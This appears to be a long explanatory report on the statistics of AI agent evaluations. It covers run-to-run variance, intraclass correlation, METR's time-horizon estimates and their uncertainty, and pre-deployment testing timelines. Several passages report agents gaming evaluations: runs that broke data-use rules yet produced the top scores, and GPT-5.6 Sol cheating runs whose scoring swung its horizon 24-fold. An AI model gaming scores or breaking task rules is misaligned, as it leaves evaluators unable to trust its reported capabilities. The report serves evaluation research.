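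The score was the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. A program that guesses would score 0.5, and the starting program scored 0.7148. With a million flights, scoring added very little error, and retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002. Nearly all of the spread between runs therefore came from what the agents did.

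The main experiment paired three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. A tester who compared two scaffolds on the same model by averaging three runs of each would find the worse one ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

Another 156 runs compared a larger model, GLM-5.3, with GLM-5.3 Flash. The next table shows how many runs each comparison would take, calculated with the power formula.

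| Comparison | Measured difference | Runs needed of each |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 against GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best and worst scaffold with GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best and worst scaffold with GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

These numbers are probably too low for a new comparison, because the scaffold rows use the widest gaps in the data, which tend to overestimate the true gaps. The larger model was better on average by seven standard errors, but with one run of each, the smaller model would score higher 28% of the time.

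Some questions can be answered with far fewer runs. Runs that followed the rules improved on the starting program by 0.028 on average, and every such run in the main experiment beat it, so one or two runs would be enough to show that these agents could improve the program at all. That is closer to what a safety tester wants to know than which of two agents is slightly better.

In 10 of the 312 main runs, the agent broke a rule about how it could use the data, and those 10 included the seven best results. Removing them lowered the top score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the averages. A tester who repeats a task to find an agent's best performance therefore has to check the best runs for rule-breaking before accepting their scores.

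Costs also varied between identical runs. In a smaller first experiment, three runs of the same pairing cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09. Across 25 pairings, the most expensive of three runs typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest, so a tester cannot set a reliable budget from a single trial run.

The 52 runs give precise results for only one task, and runs on the original data could not show how well those results would hold for another year. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the finished programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement remained. The gap between the best and worst pairings shrank from 0.0095 to 0.0021, while the spread within pairings fell only to 0.0060.

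### Intraclass correlation

A tester with repeated runs on many tasks can work out how much of the variance comes from the tasks. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + run-to-run variance)

An ICC of 1 means the agent always gets the same result on a given task, while 0 means all tasks are equally hard for it and its results differ only by chance. In the earlier example with 30 tasks, the ICC was 2/3.

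Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured it for two models with web search, using 64 runs per question on GAIA. Level 1 questions take up to about five steps, Level 2 five to ten, and Level 3 can take any number. The run-to-run variances in the table follow from the team's other figures.

| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o score | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-4o run-to-run variance | GPT-5 score | GPT-5 ICC | GPT-5 run-to-run variance |
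|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 |

GPT-4o failed 93% of its Level 3 runs, so a prediction of failure would nearly always be right. Its run-to-run variance was also lower there than at the easier levels. Its ICC was only 0.304 because it failed almost everything, which left few differences between questions to measure. Mustahsan and colleagues' conclusion from that ICC, that GPT-4o's single-run results at Level 3 are essentially unreliable, is therefore misleading.

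They also recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves too. On FRAMES, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 scored 77% with an ICC of 0.50 and GPT-4o scored 64% with an ICC of 0.74. By that rule, a tester should doubt GPT-5's lead. But to tell whether a difference between two averages is real, a tester needs the standard error of the paired difference, not the ICC.

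Estimating the ICC probably takes fewer runs than the paper suggests. The paper reports that the ICC starts higher and settles after 8 to 16 runs per question at the first two levels and after about 32 at Level 3. Most of this drift comes from the formula, which uses the variance of the questions' average scores as the between-task variance, even though those averages still vary a lot by chance when there are few runs. For GPT-5 at Level 1, this error alone would raise the ICC from 0.77 to 0.80 with two runs per question, and the paper reports 0.797. Standard formulas remove most of the bias by subtracting the run-to-run part of that variance.

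### Do results spread more than coin flips would?

The usual formulas assume that runs are independent and that each task has its own fixed chance of success. Real runs might not be independent. If a provider's servers had problems one day, for example, every run that day might do worse, and the scores of whole passes would vary more than the formulas predict.

The 60,000 software runs show no sign that runs within a pass tended to succeed or fail together. DeepSWE-preview solved 37.4% of tasks in some of its five tries but not all. If the runs were independent, that share would produce a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points between passes, and the team observed 1.5. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the prediction is 1.0 to 1.2 points and the observed value was 1.1. Both are close matches, given only ten passes each.

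The match also shows that the spread is larger with fewer tasks. On 50 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points instead of 1.5.

Other researchers report more spread than coin flips would produce. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) had ten small or inexpensive models look for 95 known security flaws in real programs, four times each, both with and without background notes. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw, it missed that flaw in at least one of the four tries. On average, a single try found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four.

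They then fitted two statistical models to the results. Both predicted the chance p of finding a flaw from the AI model's overall strength and the flaw's overall difficulty. The first treated the n tries as independent coin flips with that chance. The second, called a beta-binomial model, allowed extra spread, so that the variance of the number of successes is:

n p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1)]

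The extra spread grows as κ gets smaller. The part in square brackets has the same form as the design effect for related tasks, with ρ equal to 1/(κ + 1). The beta-binomial model fitted the data far better.

This kind of extra spread can also arise without linked runs, if models are good at different kinds of flaw. Suppose two AI models are equally strong overall, so each is predicted to have a 50% chance of finding a certain flaw. The first is better at that kind of flaw and finds it in all four tries, while the second never does. The results look extremely spread out compared with the predicted two successes each, even though neither model varied from run to run. Four tries per flaw are too few to distinguish this explanation from a real link between runs.

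Differences in skill are probably part of the answer, because another result from the same study shows that different models missed different flaws. Four tries by the best model found 65 flaws, while one try by each of the four leading models found 68 in total, on average.

Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found similar extra spread on a mathematics competition and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Accounting for this spread left the ranking of agents almost unchanged but showed that standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. UK AISI also found that a beta-binomial model fitted agents' results on GAIA better than a binomial model did.

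These findings matter most when testers use other systems' results to judge how hard a task is for a new agent, as in the regression that NIST recommends. If the regression doesn't allow for an agent being unusually good or bad at particular tasks, its intervals will be too narrow. Running the new agent several times on each task and averaging its results avoids this problem.

### Are longer tasks more variable?

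Researchers often say that results vary more on longer tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues write that small early differences grow as a run continues, so longer runs have "amplified variance". They infer this from how early the runs diverged and do not compare the variance of short and long tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, they say only that this might happen.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, make a similar claim about 106 office tasks, most of which take more than 100 steps in business software. Agents earn credit for each part they complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. In three runs of one personnel task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679, although every run began with the software in the same state. On an expense-claim task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70.

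These examples show that a single run can badly misrepresent an agent, but the team chose them to illustrate large swings. Averaged over the benchmark, the best of three runs scored about 8 points higher than a single run for the four models the team repeated. The team says variance is highest on complex tasks that involve several applications, but doesn't give figures for simple and complex tasks. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 in all three runs on the expense claim, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign of consistent failure. But an agent that did well in 30% of runs would still do badly in all three about a third of the time.

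*Beyond pass@1* (2026) proposes a "variance amplification factor", which divides the variance on long tasks by the variance on short ones. It calculates each variance across different tasks, so the factor could be high only because some long tasks are easy and others impossible, even if the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task.

That paper's theory doesn't support a steady increase either. The table shows the chance of success and the run-to-run variance of a pass-or-fail score for an agent with an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step.

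| Steps | Chance of success | Run-to-run variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 69 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.12 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.007 |

The variance rises with task length until the agent succeeds half the time, then falls as tasks get long enough that the agent fails nearly all of them. For a better agent, the variance peaks at a greater length. If the agent had a 0.1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, the variance would peak at about 700 steps.

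The best measurements here are from GAIA, where run-to-run variance fell from 0.078 at Level 1 to 0.044 at Level 3 for GPT-4o but rose from 0.054 to 0.094 for GPT-5. GPT-4o was already failing most questions at Level 1, so harder ones made its results more predictable. GPT-5 solved many of the easier questions reliably and was less consistent on the hard ones. Even GPT-5's increase is uncertain evidence about the effect of task length, because Level 3 has only 26 questions and the testers counted any run longer than two minutes as a failure.

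Smaller studies don't show a simple pattern either. In three identical runs of *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of planning and optimisation problems, the pass rate on easy tasks varied most, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. In *ContractBench* (2026), most of the disagreement between runs came from eight tasks, and many of those depended on exact timing.

At temperature zero, 86.6% of the model and task combinations in *ContractBench* gave the same result in all three runs, and the paper calls these combinations perfectly deterministic. Three matching runs can't establish that, because an agent with a 95% success rate on every task would also get three matching results about 86% of the time.

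Sorting runs by how long they took doesn't properly measure the effect of task length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated mistakes can stretch a task that needs 20 operations to 80. Long runs would then look less reliable partly because failing agents keep going. A fair test would measure length by what the task requires, such as the time a skilled person takes, and would repeat each task many times.

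Some very long tasks have no visible variance in pass-or-fail scores. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in all 12 of its runs, which took a median of 15 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The claim that these scores vary more on longer tasks is therefore mostly an inference, and the success rate is a better guide to their variance than the task's length.

Safety testers are often most interested in tasks that a new model has just begun to solve. Its success rate on some of them will be near 50%, where run-to-run variance is highest. At that rate, 25 runs give a standard error of 10 percentage points, whether the task takes a person one hour or 30. But at the earlier example's prices of $3 and $90 a run, those 25 runs would cost $75 for the short task and $2,250 for the long one.

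## METR's time horizon: wide intervals from few long tasks

The best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI agents, reports it for each model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March of that year, when the best model's horizon was about an hour. A year later METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

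The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person does.

### From passes and failures to hours

That estimate is based on Time Horizon 1.1, a set of 228 tasks in about 80 families. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

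To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to do it and calculates the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a typical task has about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

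The agent then attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks each run as a pass or a failure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that this takes about 1,000 runs per model, and that the testers choose a scaffold beforehand on a separate, smaller set of tasks.

METR fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time t, the predicted chance of success is:

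p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β says how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

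The same curve gives the 80% horizon. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so β log(h/t) = log 4, and solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, close to METR's fit for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.099, or about 1.2 hours. This curve is unusually shallow, since a task must become ten times longer for the predicted success rate to drop from 80% to 50%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length for the agents in the original paper, which is about 0.87 in the formula above. With that slope, the 80% horizon would be a fifth of the 50% horizon instead of a tenth.

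### How METR calculates the interval

METR computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates the chance involved in which tasks were picked and how the runs turned out. It draws about 80 task families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each chosen family in the same way, and then draws runs within each task. It fits the curve to this resampled data and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

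Any one task family is missing from about 37% of the resampled data sets and appears two or more times in about a quarter of them. A horizon that depends heavily on a few families will therefore vary widely between data sets.

This procedure accounts for both the choice of tasks and run-to-run variance, which few other published agent tests do. But every refit uses the same kind of curve and treats the human times as exact, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about both.

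### The end of the suite

As models improved, their horizons moved towards the longest tasks METR had.

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | February 2026 | About 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours | 16 |
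| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | March 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6 |

The estimate for Opus 4.5 came from METR's smaller original suite.

METR corrected the Opus 4.6 figure because its fitting software had mistakenly included a penalty on large values of β (regularisation), which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the suite, so a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length and overestimates the horizon. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The corrected value for Opus 4.6 was well inside the interval METR had already published, but that interval ran from 6 to 98 hours, so it would have contained almost any correction.

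Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower in relative terms than the one for Opus 4.6, but this isn't evidence of a better measurement, because the bootstrap only resamples existing tasks and can't reflect how the model would do on longer ones. The upper end of every interval for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is beyond the length of the longest task in the suite.

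Critics had noticed the shortage of long tasks much earlier. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, objected that the estimates in the most important range rested on just 14 samples. In the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of runs at tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

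The next table shows why a few long tasks are not enough to distinguish an agent with a 12-hour horizon from one with a 24-hour horizon. It gives each agent's predicted success rate at several task lengths, with β at 0.6 for both.

| Human time for the task | Horizon of 12 hours | Horizon of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 94% |
| 1.2 hours | 80% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 75% |
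| 12 hours | 50% | 60% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 47% |

The success rate of an agent with a 24-hour time horizon is never more than about 10 percentage points higher than that of an agent with a 12-hour horizon. A tester has to detect that gap to tell the two apart.

Five tasks are far too few to estimate an agent's success rate precisely. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest, the same mixture as in the earlier example with 30 tasks. If a newer agent showed this mixture on the five longest tasks, the standard error of its success rate would be 19 percentage points with six runs per task, and still 18 with unlimited runs. About 70 tasks of that length would bring the error down to 5 points.

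Shorter tasks do add information about the horizon, but only if the curve has the right shape all the way out.

Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same task add little information. Across 26 models, when one model attempted a task repeatedly, its runs all passed or all failed 83% of the time. If each run had succeeded independently with the probability given by the fitted curve, this would have happened only about 60% of the time. Their preferred statistical model therefore gives each run less weight when an AI model has attempted the same task many times. As with the security flaws in *HoF-Bench*, the reason may be that models are good at different tasks, not that the runs influence one another.

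### Five tasks, almost five hours

In a note from March 2026, METR listed what it considered the most important sources of uncertainty in its estimates.

| Source of uncertainty | Likely effect on the 50% horizon | Likely effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of two either way | Also covered by the published intervals |
| Shape of the curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models | Up by up to 100% |
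| Including public tasks | Small for most models, but 40% for Opus 4.6 | Larger; most recent models score lower without them |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps down by 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible | Perhaps up by 20%, but anything from 0 to 50% is possible |

METR ranks the choice of tasks first among the sources of uncertainty in its time horizons. It keeps most of its 228 tasks secret, but 34 are public, and a model might have seen those in training. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%. The effect was clearest for Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

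Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks, all of them public. These are the four on which Opus 4.5 had not already succeeded every time:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model with reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Generate solutions to programming-contest problems | 25% | 100% |
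| Predict the best settings for a larger model | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's damaged embedding | 50% | 100% |

METR concludes that Opus 4.6's scores on the RE-Bench tasks are probably genuine rather than the result of cheating or memorisation, and that the drop shows how much a small number of tasks can affect the result. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR also notes that these tasks ask the agent to optimise something, and that Opus 4.6 does particularly well at such tasks elsewhere too.

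That seems right, so 7 hours 11 minutes is an estimate from a slightly different sample of tasks, not a corrected figure. METR might have published that number in the first place if it had happened to build five long tasks of another kind.

More runs of the same four tasks would not have helped. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on three of them and 86% of the time on the other, so its ability on them was already clear. The data did not show whether it would do as well on other tasks of the same length, and finding out would have required new tasks.

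### A better record and a shorter horizon

The shape of the curve can also lower a model's time horizon when its results improve. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The reason is that the fit penalizes a failed run more heavily when the predicted chance of success, p, is higher. The penalty is −log(1 − p), which is 0.69 when p is 50% and 6.9 when p is 99.9%. Agents occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the fit reduces the penalty for those failures by making the whole curve shallower. The shallower curve drops below 80% at task lengths that are too short and below 50% at lengths that are too long. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

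METR tried about ten alternatives, including curves with a built-in failure rate on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. To compare them, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked how well it predicted the missing results. The original curve with a single slope shared by all models predicted best, and it implies a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6. The headline figure still uses a separate slope for each model, which is hard to justify when a shared one predicts better, though the difference is small next to an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

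Improving at very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and cannot fit the easy and hard ends separately (METR, 2026). This may help explain a result that puzzled readers when METR published its figures for Opus 4.5. The 50% horizon jumped while the 80% horizon stayed between 27 and 32 minutes, according to *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a discussion on LessWrong. That isn't good evidence that reliability had stopped improving.

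Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, objects that an 80% horizon can mean either the length at which a model solves a task of typical difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a task picked at random. Moss thinks METR roughly calculates the first, and concludes that its 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. But METR fits its curve to all the tasks together, including those that are unusually hard for their length, so the curve already largely averages over differences in difficulty. METR's own alternative fits mostly raise the 80% horizon. The published horizons could plausibly be off by a factor of two in either direction, but an error of a factor of ten is unlikely.

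### Errors in the human times

The task lengths are also uncertain. METR compared repeated human attempts at the same task and found that 80% of the times fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. When a researcher has to estimate the length, 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four.

Errors in estimated task length don't cancel out at the top of the range. Some tasks labelled as 20 hours long really take 10, but few can really take 40, because METR built hardly any tasks that long. The longest tasks are therefore shorter, on average, than labelled, so a model that passes them gets too much credit.

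METR tried two ways to measure how much errors in the task times affect its results. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. The other method, SIMEX, adds more random error to the times, measures how the horizon changes, and extends that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with error-free times. It cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and hardly affected the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. METR warns against relying on the exact figure because the same amount of added error sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

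Another flaw is that METR's task times come only from people who succeeded, leaving out those who gave up or got the task wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, because successful times understate the difficulty of tasks that many professionals fail. This adjustment is about as large as METR's adjustment for errors in the times but goes the other way, so considering only one of them gives a false idea of whether the published figures lean high or low.

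In the same analysis, including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. This adds little to the interval for Opus 4.6, which was already very wide.

### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR needed longer tasks, and in November 2026 it published results on new ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

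That pace is much faster than METR's original estimate of seven months, though it was already visible at the start of the year. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the 1.1 suite, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The post predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

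The 27-hour estimate is lower than the earlier series would predict. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best model in November should have reached nearly 70 hours. Working backwards from 27 hours at the same rate gives just under 5 hours for February, slightly below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. Either the new tasks are harder for their length, or the old suite overstated the horizons of models that could complete nearly all its tasks. METR's March note gives some reason to suspect the old suite, since most of its adjustments lowered the figure for Opus 4.6. This is only a rough check, because both the tasks and the models tested changed, but it suggests that hours measured on different suites are not directly comparable.

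*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how such a figure can sway an expert. In January Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, mainly by extending the existing trend. After the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts already looked much too conservative, although she did not take the figure literally. She pointed out that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR had to guess the lengths of those tasks more often. By November the measured horizon was 27 hours, close to her January forecast.

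The update also includes work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers judged them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A person has to grade every run, so large samples would stay expensive even if tokens became cheaper.

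### Why the trend is better known than the level

METR's interval for the horizon of Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the November pace. METR can still give the doubling time to a tenth of a month, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast the horizons grow.

If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double, and the line on a logarithmic chart would move up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that error changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

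An error in one model's horizon has little effect on the doubling time if the trend covers a long enough period. The table shows doubling times calculated from just two models, Opus 4.6 and an earlier one, using METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 and then each end of its interval. The calculations assume no error in the earlier model's horizon, which is 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5.

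| Comparison | Time between releases | Opus 4.6 at 12 hours | Opus 4.6 at 5.3 hours | Opus 4.6 at 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 | 35 months | 4.7 months | 5.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 2.5 months | 2.0 months | 30 months | 0.7 months |

The uncertainty about Opus 4.6's time horizon shifts the doubling time by about a month when growth is measured over three years, but when it is measured over ten weeks, the doubling time could be anywhere from three weeks to two and a half years. So the long-run growth is well established, but nobody could have told from Opus 4.6 alone whether progress had sped up.

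Errors that affect only the newest models distort the trend more. Several of METR's adjustments concern errors of this kind. The regularisation mistake, the errors in the human times and the shallow curve all inflated the strongest models' horizons most. If an error adds 50% to the latest horizon and nothing to the others, the end of the trend line looks too steep, and readers may mistake that for acceleration. ErnestScribbler also names a bias that the public data cannot rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than the engineers who did the easy tasks would have needed. The recent horizons would then be too low and the true growth faster than METR reports.

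### What the October reanalysis changed

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the assumption that tasks get harder for AI by the same amount with each doubling of the time humans take. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a spline, a curve that can bend but never go down, and fitted one curve for all 26 models.

The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for these models than one that takes three minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose with the logarithm of human time, almost as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

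The new curves were judged by how well they predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The spline had a lower average error than METR's curve with a shared slope on all 12 measures. The shared-slope curve had already beaten METR's published method on 11 of them. Most of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of those models' horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals, which don't account for uncertainty about the curve's shape. For the strongest models, all the curves were nearly the same.

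This weakens the case for treating any one doubling as a fixed amount of progress, but it affects the trend much less. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with a correlation above 0.99. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth.

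Their more serious warning is that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours. If 100-hour tasks are little harder for an agent than 30-hour tasks, horizons will rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. If they are much harder, horizons will stall while models are still improving. Only results on longer tasks can show which will happen.

### Extending the line

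The past trend is easier to establish than the future one. Moss fitted several kinds of growth curve to METR's data but could not determine from the data which was correct. The table gives the average predicted date for each of two future horizons.

| Kind of growth | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (a constant doubling time) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
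| Quadratic (doubling times keep shrinking) | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The forecasts for a one-month horizon differ by ten months, and those for a 125-year horizon differ by more than two and a half years. Each forecast also has a 95% interval, which is 14 to 20 months wide for the one-month horizon.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) goes further and argues that the data from METR's original study are also compatible with growth that levels off. This is true of almost any exponential trend, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, and nobody could tell from the original data when a plateau would come. METR replies that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that small changes in the data would put the plateau at very different heights. Models released after the original study have continued to support METR's position. By November 2026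 the best public horizon was about 27 times its March 2025 level, though growth may still level off.

### Hours of what kind of work?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how engineers and business people share METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge work. That argument depends on the level of the time horizon holding for real jobs, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for the trend.

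METR chose self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Its 2-hour tasks are ones that a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in 2 hours. Agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

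Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that a frontier model should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times the figure he derives from OpenAI's data (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure he derives from Google's (roughly 9 minutes).

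Much of that gap comes from Naam's starting figure, which METR did not measure. He got it by converting scores on another index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's hours. The longest 50% horizon in METR's November results is 27 hours, and an 80% horizon is normally a fifth to a tenth as long, or about 3 to 5 hours. Compared with OpenAI's 12 minutes, that reduces the gap from 133-fold to between 13-fold and 27-fold.

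A gap of that size is still far larger than most of the statistical errors in METR's estimates. Resampling METR's tasks cannot reveal it, because the bootstrap only estimates how much the horizon might change with another set of similar tasks. Real research inside a company consists of different tasks, with unclear goals and no scoring program, and some of the tasks that staff give an agent may be impossible for anyone.

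## Testing in the weeks before a release

METR needs about 1,000 runs to estimate one model's time horizon, and its machines could in theory finish them in a day. But the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because people have to prepare and check the runs. Outside evaluators have often had less time than that before a model's release.

### How METR tests a model

METR starts by connecting to the new model and learning how it behaves. For an unreleased model, staff set up access controls and debug a connection that may work differently from earlier ones. For a downloadable model, they look for a company that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks.

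Next, the staff work on elicitation using a small development set of tasks. They choose a scaffold, which may be the developer's own, and fix failures caused by the set-up rather than the model. They then run every task in the larger test set six times, and they often have to restart some runs because machines break or a task needs repair.

When the runs finish, the staff check whether the token budget was large enough and whether the agent cheated, for example by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. They use language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and they flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which scores to change.

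Scoring decisions can matter more than the number of runs. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the time horizon was 11.3 hours if the cheating runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. More runs would not have settled how to score the cheating, which made a 24-fold difference.

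### How long evaluators have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects testing times from developers' and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 compiled the list and a person only spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The table shows some of the entries.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
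| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
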